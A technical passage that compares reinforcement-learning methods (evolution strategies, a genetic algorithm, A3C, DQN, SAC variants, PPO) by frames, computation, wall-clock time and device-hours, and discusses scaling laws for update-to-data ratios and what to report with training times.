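For the same reason, a method with a large speedup isn't necessarily fast. A3C has the smallest speedup in the table, yet it clearly outperformed the other three methods when all four ran on 16 cores.

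### Why evolution strategies parallelise well

A3C runs all its threads on one machine, where they share the memory that holds the weights. If each thread instead sent its gradients to another machine, each gradient would take about 6.8 megabytes, because the neural network has 1.7 million weights. At the assumed speeds, a thread finishes a five-step segment every 17 milliseconds, so it would send about 390 megabytes per second. Sixteen threads would send 6 gigabytes per second and need the updated weights back at the same rate, far more than a 10-gigabit network link can carry.

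ES workers exchange only their returns, one number per episode. For an update to the central weights that uses 10,000 episodes, each worker receives about 40 kilobytes. Salimans and colleagues ran this on ordinary rented machines with no special networking. They add that methods with a value function are inherently sequential because the value estimates need several updates to catch up each time the policy changes significantly.

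Salimans and colleagues tested the scaling by training a simulated humanoid to walk, and took the median time over seven runs to reach a score of 6,000. One machine with 18 cores needed about 11 hours, while 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total needed 10 minutes. That is 66 times as fast on 80 times as many cores, an efficiency of 82%. They call the speedup linear, which is fair, since exactly linear scaling would have given a little over 8 minutes and both reported times are round numbers.

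The scaling stops when there are more workers than episodes to run, and it can weaken earlier. Asseman, Antoine and Ozcan (2020), in *Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution on Distributed FPGAs for Reinforcement Learning Problems*, ran the GA on 416 FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Each chip held two complete copies of the Atari console, the image processing and the network, so 832 games could run at once.

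Each generation has 1,001 networks, so 832 fill every place in the first round and 169 are left for a second. If the games last equally long, the generation takes as long as it would with 501 places, and 40% of the capacity sits idle. This may partly explain why a billion frames took about 30 minutes, or roughly 560,000 frames per second, when the hardware could in theory produce 1.2 million. Asseman and colleagues ran several experiments at once to use the idle places. They attribute most of the remaining loss to the host computer, which sends out new weights and collects scores.

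### Time and device-hours

Wall-clock time is how long a researcher waits for a run to finish. Device-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours each ran, are closer to what the run costs. Parallel hardware can greatly reduce wall-clock time while leaving device-hours unchanged or slightly higher.

| Run | Hardware | Wall-clock time | Device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES, Humanoid | 18 cores | 11 hours | 198 core-hours |
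| ES, Humanoid | 1,440 cores | 10 minutes | 240 core-hours |
| A3C, Atari, 320 million frames | 16 cores | 1 day | 384 core-hours |
| ES, Atari, 1 billion frames | 720 cores | 1 hour | 720 core-hours |
| GA, Atari, 1 billion frames | 720 cores | 1 hour | 720 core-hours |
| GA, Atari, 1 billion frames | 48 cores | 16 hours | 768 core-hours |
| GA, Atari, 1 billion frames | 48 cores and GPUs | 4 hours | 192 core-hours plus GPU-hours |
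| GA, Atari, 1 billion frames, smaller network | 416 FPGAs | 30 minutes | 208 FPGA-hours |

On Humanoid, the larger cluster used 21% more core-hours and returned the result 66 times as fast. Few researchers would refuse that trade.

In the Atari rows, ES finished 24 times as fast as A3C but used 1.9 times as many core-hours, although the two runs needed about the same number of network operations, roughly 250 million U each. Emulation explains much of the gap in core-hours, because ES played three times as many frames. At the speeds assumed in the table at the start of this section, ES should take 1.4 times as much processor time as A3C. The rest of the gap could come from processors waiting for long episodes to end, virtual batch normalisation, differences between the processors used, or rounding, since "about one hour" is not a precise figure.

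The GA's move from a cluster to a desktop computer shows the opposite trade. Without GPUs, Clune and colleagues needed 16 hours on the desktop, or 768 core-hours, which is within 7% of the cluster's total, as expected when episodes are independent. With GPUs, the desktop takes four hours, still four times as long as 720 cores.

Device-hours can only be added or compared within one kind of device. DQN's eight days on a GPU are 192 GPU-hours, which can't be compared directly with A3C's 384 core-hours. Both could be converted to money, though prices change from year to year. They could also be converted to energy. The FPGA machine draws about 4 kilowatts, so its 30-minute run used about 2 kilowatt-hours, but the other papers don't give a power figure.

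Runs with the same number of frames can require different amounts of computation. To fit the network into the FPGAs' fast memory, Asseman and colleagues stored numbers with 16 bits and removed the 512-unit layer, which cut the network from about 4 million weights to 134,272. A forward pass takes about 7.8 million multiply-adds, around half as many as in the padded network that the GA probably used. Some of the FPGAs' advantage therefore comes from doing less computation.

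### What GPU simulators changed

Established benchmarks for robot control run one copy of the robot on a CPU. Kim and colleagues used four of them, with 40 tasks in total. Newer simulators, such as Isaac Lab, ManiSkill, Genesis and MuJoCo Playground, compute the physics on a GPU and can run thousands of copies at once. They generate experience so quickly that learning has become the slow part of many runs.

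Simulating thousands of robots at once favoured PPO, because discarding experience hardly matters when the simulator replaces it almost immediately. The usual off-policy methods make one or more gradient updates for every new step, so they can't keep up with the data from that many robots.

Kim and colleagues adapted SAC to the new conditions by updating much less often. Their settings for the two kinds of simulator show how far the balance moved:

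| | GPU simulators | CPU simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | 1,024 | 1 |
| Gradient updates | 2 per 1,024 steps | 1 per step |
| Minibatch size | 2,048 | 512 |
| Training examples per new step | 4 | 512 |

With the GPU simulators, a run of 50 million steps uses about 98,000 updates, compared with 50 million at one update per step. To learn enough from so few updates, the researchers used a larger minibatch and a network of 2.5 million weights, where 0.2 to 0.5 million is usual. A GPU processes many examples in parallel, so a few large updates finish sooner than many small ones. In their tests, larger minibatches, larger networks and fewer updates per step all made the robot learn faster in wall-clock time.

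Kim and colleagues then compared FlashSAC with PPO on a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, after training in simulation. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training before the robot could walk stably on flat ground, and PPO needed about 3 hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. FlashSAC was therefore about 9 times faster for walking and 5 times faster for stairs, which they round up to "nearly an order of magnitude". The target is stable walking or climbing on a real robot rather than a score. The times are therefore easy to understand but less exact, since someone has to judge when two robots walk equally well.

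On simulated tasks with few joints, such as four-legged walking, FlashSAC was only slightly better than PPO. Its advantage was larger with humanoids and robot hands, where the recent experience PPO learns from covers too little of what the robot might do.

### Rankings that change with the axis

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks, plotting the same training runs against steps and against time. TD-MPC2 is a *model-based* method, meaning it learns to predict the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan.

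SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned in fewer steps than PPO, but PPO often reached strong scores in less wall-clock time. In finger-spin, where a simulated finger has to spin an object, SAC and TD-MPC2 were clearly ahead by steps and PPO was clearly ahead by time.

PPO ran 2,048 copies of the task at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran one. Hamed and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their result as a comparison of common configurations. The time axis measures how long these methods take as people usually run them, and it gives little indication of how fast SAC could be. FlashSAC is evidence that a version of SAC with 1,024 copies can match PPO on simple tasks and beat it on hard ones. TD-MPC2 may be harder to speed up this way, because earlier work that Hamed and colleagues cite found that it became less stable with more copies.

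The two sets of plots also use different statistics. The plots against steps show the mean of six runs. The plots against time show all six but emphasise the best one, so a reader who compares the bold curves is comparing average performance with a lucky run. The time axis is also an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step over part of a run. This leaves out anything that happens only once, such as compiling the program.

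Planning can make action selection the slowest part of an algorithm. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt, a model-based agent, with MR.Q, which does no planning. Newt learns one model of many tasks and uses it to try out sequences of actions before acting. MR.Q also learns to predict what comes next, but only to improve the internal features from which it estimates values. Over 10 million steps in each of five groups of tasks, MR.Q reached high scores in fewer hours than Newt.

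MR.Q also led Newt when compared by steps, although model-based methods like Newt have a reputation for using data well. On a combined set of 200 tasks, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 after 2 million steps, against 0.08 for Newt, and it kept a smaller lead until the two converged to similar final scores. Its lead is larger when measured by wall-clock time. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained on Nvidia A100 GPUs and report 12 to 60 hours per run but don't break this down by method, so their plots are the only evidence of how much time MR.Q saves.

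Whether MR.Q is fast depends on the algorithms it is compared with. In the camera-based tasks of Kim and colleagues, MR.Q reached high final scores, but its prediction model required extra computation, and FlashSAC learned faster in wall-clock time.

### Matching methods by run time

Some researchers use time to set fair frame budgets. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolutionary Negatively Correlated Search*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) proposed an evolutionary method that keeps six networks and encourages them to differ. They compared it with A3C, PPO and canonical ES, another evolution strategy, on ten Atari games. They argued that giving every method the same number of frames would be unfair, because methods that use backpropagation work so differently.

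They therefore ran canonical ES and A3C on the same hardware for the same time and found that ES processed about 2.5 times as many frames, so they allowed 100 million game frames for the evolutionary methods and 40 million for A3C and PPO.

The measured ratio of 2.5 is believable because it falls between two estimates. At the assumed speeds, ES would play 2.2 times as many frames as A3C if A3C makes one forward pass per decision, and 2.8 times as many if it makes two. Applying the measured ratio to the other methods is much more doubtful.

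Zhang and colleagues didn't time PPO, which usually trains on each step three or four times, whereas A3C trains on it once. With three rounds of training, PPO needs about 10 U per decision, and on one core it would play only about 16 million frames while ES plays 100 million. The budget of 40 million frames is then too generous. On a machine with a GPU, PPO's large minibatches could run so quickly that 40 million is too strict. Zhang and colleagues don't name the hardware, so a reader can't tell whether the budget is too generous or too strict.

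The paper also gives no timing for its own method, which tests six candidate networks at a time, with one game each, and so can't use more than six processors for play. Canonical ES can test many more candidates in each cycle. On six cores the two might play at similar speeds, but on a cluster ES would play many times as fast, and equal frame budgets would no longer take equal time. The paper's claim that the new method wins in half the computation time has the same problem. It rests on giving the new method 50 million frames instead of 100 million, which takes half the time only if each frame takes equally long for both methods.

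Small budgets and few runs (three per method on each game) add to the doubt. A3C scored −21, the lowest possible score, in all three Pong runs, so it had evidently learned nothing useful. The one-day A3C of Mnih and colleagues scored 11.4 after eight times as many frames. Either A3C needed longer here or something was wrong with the setup.

Matching by run time is still a sensible aim, since people have limited time. It would have been more convincing to run every method for the same number of hours on one named machine and report how many frames each played.

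### What to report with a time

A training time means little without details of the hardware, including the model and number of processors. Mnih and colleagues name the GPU that trained DQN but describe A3C's hardware only as 16 CPU cores, and a core from 2016 may be several times slower than a new one. Kim and colleagues name both the CPU and the GPU. Other jobs on the same machine can also slow a run, so it helps to know whether it ran alone.

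The rest of the setup matters just as much:

- the simulator, and how many copies of the environment ran at once
- the size of the network and the precision of its arithmetic
- whether the time covers compilation, test episodes and saving results, and whether someone measured it for the whole run or calculated it from an average speed
- the score reached in that time, with the number of runs and whether the figure is their mean or the best of them
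- device-hours for each kind of processor.

The number of frames or steps belongs in the same table as the wall-clock time, because it doesn't go out of date. A time measured in 2017 depends on computers that few people still use. If the paper also gives the number of steps, a later researcher can measure the time per step on a current machine, as in the FlashSAC protocol, and work out how long the old method would take today.

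## DQN, A3C, evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games

Such and colleagues compared four training methods by frames, network operations, wall-clock time and scores. They ran the GA themselves and took the scores of DQN, A3C and ES from earlier papers. Because the GA was deliberately simple, they compared it with the plain form of DQN.

### The games and the runs

Limited computing power restricted them to 13 games. They picked five in which ES had done well (Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Venture and Zaxxon) and four in which it had done badly (Amidar, Enduro, Seaquest and Skiing). They chose the other four in alphabetical order (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis).

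The GA ran five times on each game, from different random starting networks, and the reported result is the median. Each run had a population of 1,000 plus the elite, and the GA settings were the same for all 13 games. The image processing and the random no-op starts were the same as DQN's.

The GA first trained for a billion game frames, as ES had. Its scores were still rising, so Such and colleagues also report a run of six billion frames. For DQN, they used published scores from 200 million frames of training, because DQN takes much longer to train.

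| | DQN | A3C | ES | GA | GA, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations | 1.25 billion U | 1 billion U | 250 million U | 250 million U | 1.5 billion U |
| Wall-clock time | 7–10 days | 4 days | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Hardware | 1 GPU | 16 cores | 720 cores | 720 cores | 720 cores |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
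| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 850 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,442 | −6,502 | −5,541 |

The GA scores come from the revised paper, as Asseman and colleagues quote them. All the Skiing scores are negative, and the one closest to zero is the best.

### Ranking the methods

| Measure | Order, best first |
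|---|---|
| Game frames | DQN; then A3C, ES and the GA, level; then the longer GA run |
| Network operations | ES and the GA, level; A3C; DQN; the longer GA run |
| Wall-clock time | ES and the GA, about level; the longer GA run; A3C; DQN |
| Core-hours (without DQN, which used a GPU) | ES and the GA, 720; A3C, 1,536; the longer GA run, 4,320 |
| Games with the best score | A3C, 4; DQN, ES and the GA, 3 each |

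DQN uses the fewest frames, a fifth as many as the shorter GA run, but takes the longest. The longer GA run is third fastest but uses the most frames, operations and core-hours. The algorithms can hardly be ranked by score. If the longer GA run replaces the shorter one, A3C and the GA each score highest on four games, DQN on three and ES on two.

A3C's rank by operations is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper listed it with 2.24 billion U, which would be the most of any method, and with 1.28 billion frames, which fits its four-day scores.

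The GA can also be compared with each rival in turn. The table gives the number of games, out of 13, in which the method on the left has the higher score:

| | Beats DQN | Beats A3C | Beats ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA, 1 billion frames | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GA, 6 billion frames | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Random search, 1 billion frames | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The GA's longer run is the closest to DQN in computation, at 1.5 billion U against 1.25 billion. It beat DQN on seven of the 13 games and lost on six, using 30 times as many frames and roughly a thirtieth of the wall-clock time.

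Counting wins gives a narrow lead as much weight as a huge one. In Asterix, A3C scored 12 times as much as the GA, but in Amidar it won by only 264 points to 263. The GA beat DQN in Gravitar by 476 to 473. With three or four games this close out of 13, a 6–7 or 7–6 record can't show that either method is better.

The choice of games also affects the count. The GA's wins after a billion frames divide as follows:

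| Games | Against DQN | Against A3C | Against ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES had done well (5) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ES had done badly (4) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alphabetical choice (4) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The GA and ES tend to succeed in the same games, so including five games that suit ES helped the GA against DQN and A3C. On the four games that were not selected this way, the GA won one of its eight comparisons with those two algorithms. Four games are too few to settle the matter, and in a later test on 59 games, described below, the GA did much better against DQN.

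### Random search

Such and colleagues also ran random search, which keeps the best of many untrained networks, to check that the GA was learning anything. They gave it about as many frames as the shorter GA run. Episodes last at most 20,000 frames, so a billion frames are enough to try tens of thousands of networks.

The GA beat random search by a statistically significant margin in all 13 games, so selection and mutation improve the networks. But random search beat DQN in three games, ES in three and A3C in six, although it doesn't use one network's results to choose the next.

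Random search found some networks that play well. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between rows of moving icebergs to build an igloo, then enter it for a large reward. One random network made 17 moves in the right order, built the igloo, went in, and started again on the next level, scoring 3,620. A lucky sequence of moves could explain one good game, so Such and colleagues tested the network in 200 more games, each starting with a random number of idle steps. Its median score was 3,170, about three quarters of the reference human's 4,335. DQN scored 797 after more than a week of training.

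The earlier version of the paper, which used a population of 5,000, reports how soon the GA passed each other algorithm's final score. In Frostbite, Venture and Skiing, it passed DQN's final score in the first generation, before any selection. A generation of 5,000 episodes uses at most 100 million frames, half as many as DQN used. The GA therefore needed less data than DQN in these three games, although it is usually considered data-inefficient.

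Such and colleagues conclude that many Atari games may be easier than the low scores of well-known algorithms suggest. They think good policies are common near randomly initialized networks, and that following the gradient doesn't always lead towards them.

The algorithms were also unusually weak in these games. A3C scored 23 in Venture and 94 in Kangaroo, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing. For Frostbite from human starts, Mnih and colleagues report 157 points for DQN, 1,448 for Double DQN and 2,930 for Prioritized DQN. Fairly small changes to DQN therefore removed much of its weakness, so a win over the original DQN in Frostbite is weak evidence about gradient methods in general.

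Random search can identify such games with little computation. It scored lower than DQN in ten of the 13 games, often by a wide margin. In the earlier version of the paper, it scored 559 in Seaquest against DQN's 5,861, so a high score in that game is much better evidence of learning than a high score in Frostbite.

### Different starts, different scores

The A3C scores come from human starts, while all the others come from random no-op starts, which are usually easier. Such and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they had no set of human starts to test the GA on.

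DQN's published scores show how much this can matter, because both kinds exist:

| Game | DQN, no-op starts | DQN, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 133 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 125 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,794 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 831 |

The two columns come from different papers and perhaps from separately trained networks, so the starting positions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the human-start score is lower in all 12 games that have both scores (Skiing has only one).

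Such and colleagues use DQN's no-op scores, which A3C and the GA each beat in five of those 12 games. If DQN's scores came from human starts, as A3C's did, A3C would win eight and the GA nine. If human starts lowered A3C's scores as much as they apparently lowered DQN's, the published table makes A3C look considerably worse than it was.

The A3C comparison can be checked against A2C, the synchronous version of A3C that Salimans and colleagues trained for 320 million frames and tested from the same no-op starts as ES. After a billion frames, the GA beats A2C in seven of the 13 games. It beats A3C's one-day scores in seven games and its four-day scores in six. The GA's result against this family of methods is therefore fairly stable, although none of these papers tested a four-day A3C agent from no-op starts.

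### Missing error bars

Only the GA and random search have error bars, because the papers that supplied the scores for DQN, A3C and ES didn't report any. Those three algorithms have one score per game, with no indication of how much it might vary between training runs.

For ES, that difference can be very large. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, reimplemented the method of Salimans and colleagues with help from OpenAI and trained it three times on each of eight games. They stopped after the equivalent of an hour on 800 cores, or a billion frames if that came first. Three of the games show the spread:

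| Game | Published ES score | Three new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 147.5 | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 |
| Enduro | 95 | 71; 36; 25 |
| Seaquest | 1,390 | 1,006; 898; 887 |

In Enduro, the published ES score beats the GA's by 95 to 60, but two of the three new ES runs scored below 60. In Seaquest, every new ES run beat the GA's 798, though by much less than the published ES score did.

The GA's scores also changed between the two versions of the paper. In Kangaroo, the earlier version reported 8,667 after a billion frames, above DQN's 7,259, and the revised version reported 3,790. The earlier version used each run's highest 30-episode average from any generation, which is biased upwards in the same way as the score of the best policy found during training. The revised version also cut the population from 5,000 to 1,000, so the bias may not explain the whole drop.

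### The choice of rivals

Such and colleagues call comparisons of this kind "apples and oranges". They describe theirs as preliminary because they couldn't do enough runs or test enough games to show that the methods differ significantly. They mainly conclude that all the methods perform roughly similarly, each doing well in different games. The evidence supports this conclusion for the 2015–2017 versions of the algorithms.

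Such and colleagues also defend comparing their GA with the original DQN. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, had already combined several improvements to DQN in one agent and compared it with DQN and six other published agents. Such and colleagues took their DQN scores from that paper but left Rainbow out. They reasoned that their GA was also a basic version, without the many refinements that researchers have developed for genetic algorithms.

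This is a reasonable way to compare two ideas at a similar stage of development. But readers can't use it to choose a method, because the refinements to DQN already existed and those to the GA had not yet been shown to work on networks of this size. The one exception is Skiing, where the GA scored higher than every agent in the Rainbow paper.

### A walking robot and a maze

Such and colleagues also tested the GA on Humanoid, a simulated robot that ES had trained to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 cores. The network receives 376 numbers that describe the robot's position and movement, and sets the force at 17 joints. The reward increases for standing and moving forward, and decreases for wasted energy and hard impacts.

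The GA passed a score of 6,000, the usual standard for solving the task, after about 1,500 generations, while ES needed about 100. The GA's result followed an extensive search for good settings, whereas the Atari settings had needed no such search on the games themselves.

Counting generations probably understates the gap between the GA and ES. In each GA generation, 12,501 networks played five episodes each, or about 62,500 episodes. If ES used its usual 10,000 episodes per update, the GA needed about 90 times as many episodes overall.

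Such and colleagues don't know why the GA did so badly here, especially as genetic algorithms had worked well on robot control before. The random-search result suggests one possible reason, which they didn't test. Atari has only 18 actions, and a random network can have a useful strategy by chance. Walking requires 17 joints to work together at every step, so there may be far fewer good policies near the starting point.

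Their third task was a maze, seen from above as an 84-by-84-pixel image, in which a small robot gets more reward the closer it finishes to the goal. Dead ends near the goal trap an agent that simply tries to get closer. They ran all the methods on this task themselves, using A2C instead of A3C because they had no A3C code. The GA, ES, DQN and A2C all failed.

ES did worse than the GA. It got stuck at a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, probably because it improves the average score of its perturbed networks. If many of them crash there, the average falls even when a few get through, whereas the GA can build on those few.

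A version of the GA that ignored reward and selected networks for ending up in new places did reach the goal. This method, called *novelty search*, had already solved a simpler version of the maze with much smaller networks. The result shows how easily a population method can change what it selects for, but the maze was designed to make agents that only pursue reward fail.

### Later comparisons on games

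Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their version of OpenAI's ES with *canonical ES*, a simpler method from the 1970s. Canonical ES perturbs the central weights, keeps the best 50 of 798 perturbed networks, and moves the centre to their weighted average, without estimating a gradient or using an optimiser. After the equivalent of five hours on 800 cores, canonical ES did significantly better in 9 of 24 paired runs and significantly worse in 7.

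Training for five hours instead of one significantly improved canonical ES in 16 of the 24 cases. After six billion frames, the GA did better than ES on eight of the 13 games and worse on five, but ES had trained for only one billion frames and might also have improved with more.

The longer runs also produced some strange policies. In Q*bert, one canonical ES run averaged 263,242 points because its network exploited a bug that awards points without advancing the game, though the bug worked in only 8 of 30 test episodes. In Seaquest, most runs of both methods ended up with a policy of diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

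Asseman and colleagues repeated the GA experiment on 59 games with their FPGA machine. They used sticky actions and compared the GA with DQN scores that Machado and colleagues had also obtained with sticky actions. Both methods had 200 million frames, so this is also a fairer test of data efficiency. The GA beat DQN in 30 games. After six billion frames, it beat DQN's 200-million-frame scores in 36 games.

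The scores in Asseman and colleagues' table put the GA ahead in 32 games at equal frames, two more than they seem to have counted. The two extra games are evidently Tennis and Pitfall, where the GA learned to do nothing. Bad play loses points in both games, so a network that never acts finishes with 0, while DQN finished below zero. It is sensible to leave these games out, as they seem to have done.

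On the original 13 games, the GA beat DQN on seven when both used the same number of frames, and on six when the GA used five times as many. Seaquest shows why the GA did no worse with fewer frames. DQN scored 5,861 there with no-op starts but 1,486 with sticky actions, while the GA scored 2,854 with sticky actions.

Two differences in scoring favour the GA. Its score is the average of five episodes played by the best network in the population, apparently the same five used to select it as the best of 20. If all 20 were equally good, the winner's average would be nearly two standard errors too high. DQN's score is the average of its last 100 training episodes, when it was still making some random moves. The GA's 30 out of 59 probably overstates its strength a little, but the result is close enough to a draw to support the 2017 conclusion.

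Asseman and colleagues also found that networks trained with no-op starts failed after slight changes to the game. The GA scores from 2017 may therefore depend on the game behaving almost exactly as it did in training. The Frostbite network played well in 200 test games, but those games differed only in the number of idle steps at the start.

### Combining the two approaches

*Genetic-Gated Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Choi and colleagues, 2018) combines a genetic algorithm with A2C. All 64 members of the population share one set of weights, but each has its own list of zeros and ones that switches units in the last hidden layer on or off. The members play, and the genetic algorithm selects, mixes and mutates the lists. Backpropagation then trains the shared weights, using only the best member's list.

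The hybrid trained for 200 million frames in four hours on one GPU. It beat A2C, which had 320 million frames, in 39 of 50 games and lost in eight. Its published comparison with the GA includes six of the 13 games. The hybrid won five of them with a fifth of the GA's frames, including Assault by 15,147 to 819. In Venture it scored 0, as A2C did, while the GA scored 810. The gradient method's failure to explore apparently carried over to the hybrid.

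Their table also repeats a mismatch from Such and colleagues' paper by placing A3C's human-start scores beside the other algorithms' no-op scores. Most of its DQN scores come from no-op starts, but the 54 points for Venture match DQN's human-start score, while the no-op score is 163.

Chang and colleagues added the same genetic switches to PPO and tested the hybrid on eight simulated robot tasks. In most tasks it was slightly behind ordinary PPO early in training and ahead later, so a comparison at a small training budget would have favoured PPO.

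### How gradient methods moved ahead on Atari

The original DQN is now a weak opponent. Clark and colleagues tested newer agents with sticky actions in 2025, so their scores can stand beside those of Asseman and colleagues:

| Game | GA, 6 billion frames | DQN, 200 million | Rainbow, 200 million | BTR, 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,912 | 2,867 | 16,547 | 221,819 |
| Beam Rider | 1,487 | 5,701 | 6,084 | 75,190 |
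| Frostbite | 7,242 | 280 | 8,310 | 13,768 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

BTR used a thirtieth of the GA's frames but scored 76 times as much in Asterix and almost twice as much in Frostbite, one of the GA's best games. Rainbow also beat the GA in all four games. This GA is the plain one from 2017, while BTR builds on ten years of work on value-based methods. A modern evolutionary method might do much better, but the plain GA is no longer close to the best gradient methods.

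The GA also no longer has much of a speed advantage on ordinary hardware. At the speed Clune and colleagues reached on a desktop in 2018, six billion frames take 24 hours. Clark and colleagues designed their agent, BTR with an added memory, to train within a day on one high-end desktop. The GA can still finish much sooner on hundreds of processors.

The GA can't compete when experience is limited. Its fastest generations, in Gravitar, used about 3.4 million game frames each. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames, so the GA would run out about an eighth of the way through its first generation.

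## Trading data against computation within one algorithm

The 2017 table by Such and colleagues gives one computation figure for DQN, which applies only when DQN updates its weights once every four decisions. Updating after every decision would nearly quadruple the computation for the same number of frames, but DQN would probably need fewer frames to reach a given score.

Changing an algorithm's *update-to-data ratio*, the number of gradient updates per step of new experience, trades data against computation. DQN's ratio is 0.25, SAC's is usually 1, and BBF's best published result uses 8. Many papers write "replay ratio" instead, which *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) treats as a narrower name for the same concept.

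Each algorithm therefore has a curve of possible trade-offs between data and computation, and a comparison that runs each algorithm at one setting shows only one point on each curve. In Feigenbaum and colleagues' Atari 100k results, an ensemble of five BBF networks at a replay ratio of 2 beat a single BBF at the same ratio but took 8.1 times as many GPU-hours. A single BBF at a ratio of 8 makes four times as many updates as one at 2, so it should take at most about four times as long, and its published score is higher than the ensemble's. The scores come from different papers, but they suggest that raising the ratio would have improved the score more than the ensemble did, with less computation.

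### The data law

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured such curves on 12 simulated robot tasks. They ran BRO, a version of SAC with a larger, regularised network, on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, and ordinary SAC on four from OpenAI Gym. They ran PQL, an algorithm built for thousands of parallel simulations, on one task from Isaac Gym. For each ratio σ they found the number of steps D that the algorithm needed to reach a target return, and fitted

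D(σ) = D_min + (β / σ)^α

The second term shrinks as the ratio rises, because more updates extract more from each step. D_min is the experience the agent needs however many updates it makes. On DeepMind Control the fit is

D(σ) = D_min × (1 + (0.45 / σ)^0.74)

In Cheetah Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, D_min is 350,000 steps. The formula gives 544,000 steps at a ratio of 1 and 392,000 at a ratio of 8.

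The other settings have to change with the ratio. On DeepMind Control, the best minibatch size fell as σ^−0.47 and the best learning rate as σ^−0.26. Rybkin and colleagues attribute the smaller minibatches to overfitting. At a high ratio the program already trains on each record many times, and large minibatches add more repeats, so the network fits its stored data well but estimates value poorly in the situations that the improved policy now reaches. The lower learning rate slows the growth of the weights. Researchers associate that growth with *plasticity loss*, a declining ability to fit new targets.

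On OpenAI Gym, settings chosen by these rules beat settings tuned at one ratio and kept for all the others, and the advantage grew with the ratio. An experiment that raises only the ratio will therefore understate the performance possible at a high ratio.

### The compute law and the frontier

Rybkin and colleagues calculate the computation needed to reach the target as

C(σ) = 10 × N × B(σ) × σ × D(σ)

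where N is the number of weights in the network and B the minibatch size. The product σ × D is the number of updates, and multiplying it by B gives the number of training examples. Each example then takes 10 operations per weight.

Training a language model is usually counted as 6 operations per weight per example, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A value-based robot learner needs three forward passes: one through the policy network to choose the next action, one through the target network to value that action, and one through the network being trained. Adding the backward pass gives 3 × 2 + 4 = 10 operations per weight, or 5 U. DQN has no separate policy network, so it needs 4 U, including the target network.

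The formula gives these costs for Cheetah Run with BRO's 4.92 million weights:

| Ratio | Steps | Minibatch | Updates | Compute (10¹⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 891,000 | 1,088 | 223,000 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 674,000 | 784 | 337,000 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 544,000 | 560 | 544,000 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 466,000 | 400 | 932,000 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 419,000 | 288 | 1.68 million | 2.38 |
| 8 | 392,000 | 208 | 3.13 million | 3.21 |

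The rows form a *frontier*, along which using less data always takes more computation. Someone with a limit on data should choose the lowest ratio that meets it, which is about 2.4 for a limit of 450,000 steps. Someone with a limit on computation should choose the highest ratio that fits within it. No ratio meets a data limit of 300,000 steps, because that is below D_min.

Suppose a rival algorithm reaches the same return in 450,000 steps with 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. BRO at a ratio of 2.4 also needs 450,000 steps but only 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the rival is worse at that point. Comparing the rival only with BRO at a ratio of 1 would miss this, because the rival would seem to trade extra computation for a saving in data.

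The amount of data that extra computation saves varies between benchmarks. On DeepMind Control, raising the ratio from 1 to 8 saves 28% of the data and takes 2.1 times the computation. On OpenAI Gym, the fitted formulas give a 55% data saving for 1.8 times the computation. At the low end of the Gym curve, cutting the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25 saves only 6% of the computation and takes 50% more data.

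These figures leave out the training of the policy network, which Rybkin and colleagues put at 12 operations per weight for each example. They omit it because the program trains the policy once per step and the value network σ times. Including it would add 12 to 80 at a ratio of 8, and 12 to 10 at a ratio of 1. If the two networks are equally large, as they assume, and use the same minibatches, the total computation in Cheetah Run rises by 12% between those ratios, rather than by a factor of 2.1. High ratios may therefore save data for less extra computation than the published law implies.

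### Putting a price on data

To choose a point on the frontier, one needs a common unit for data and computation. Rybkin and colleagues use the budget

F = C + δ × D

where δ is the price of one step, expressed in operations. They set δ to imitate wall-clock time, at 10¹⁰ for DeepMind Control and only 10⁴ for Isaac Gym, whose simulator produces steps almost for free.

For a worked example, take a GPU that performs 10¹³ operations a second. If the simulator produces 1,000 steps a second, the GPU could do 10¹⁰ operations in the time of one step, so δ is 10¹⁰. A slower simulator raises the price in proportion. These are the resulting training times for Cheetah Run, in minutes, if simulation and learning take turns:

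| Ratio | 10,000 steps a second | 1,000 a second | 100 a second | 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | 35 | 168 | 1,504 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 33 | 134 | 1,144 |
| 1 | 26 | 34 | 116 | 931 |
| 2 | 31 | 38 | 108 | 807 |
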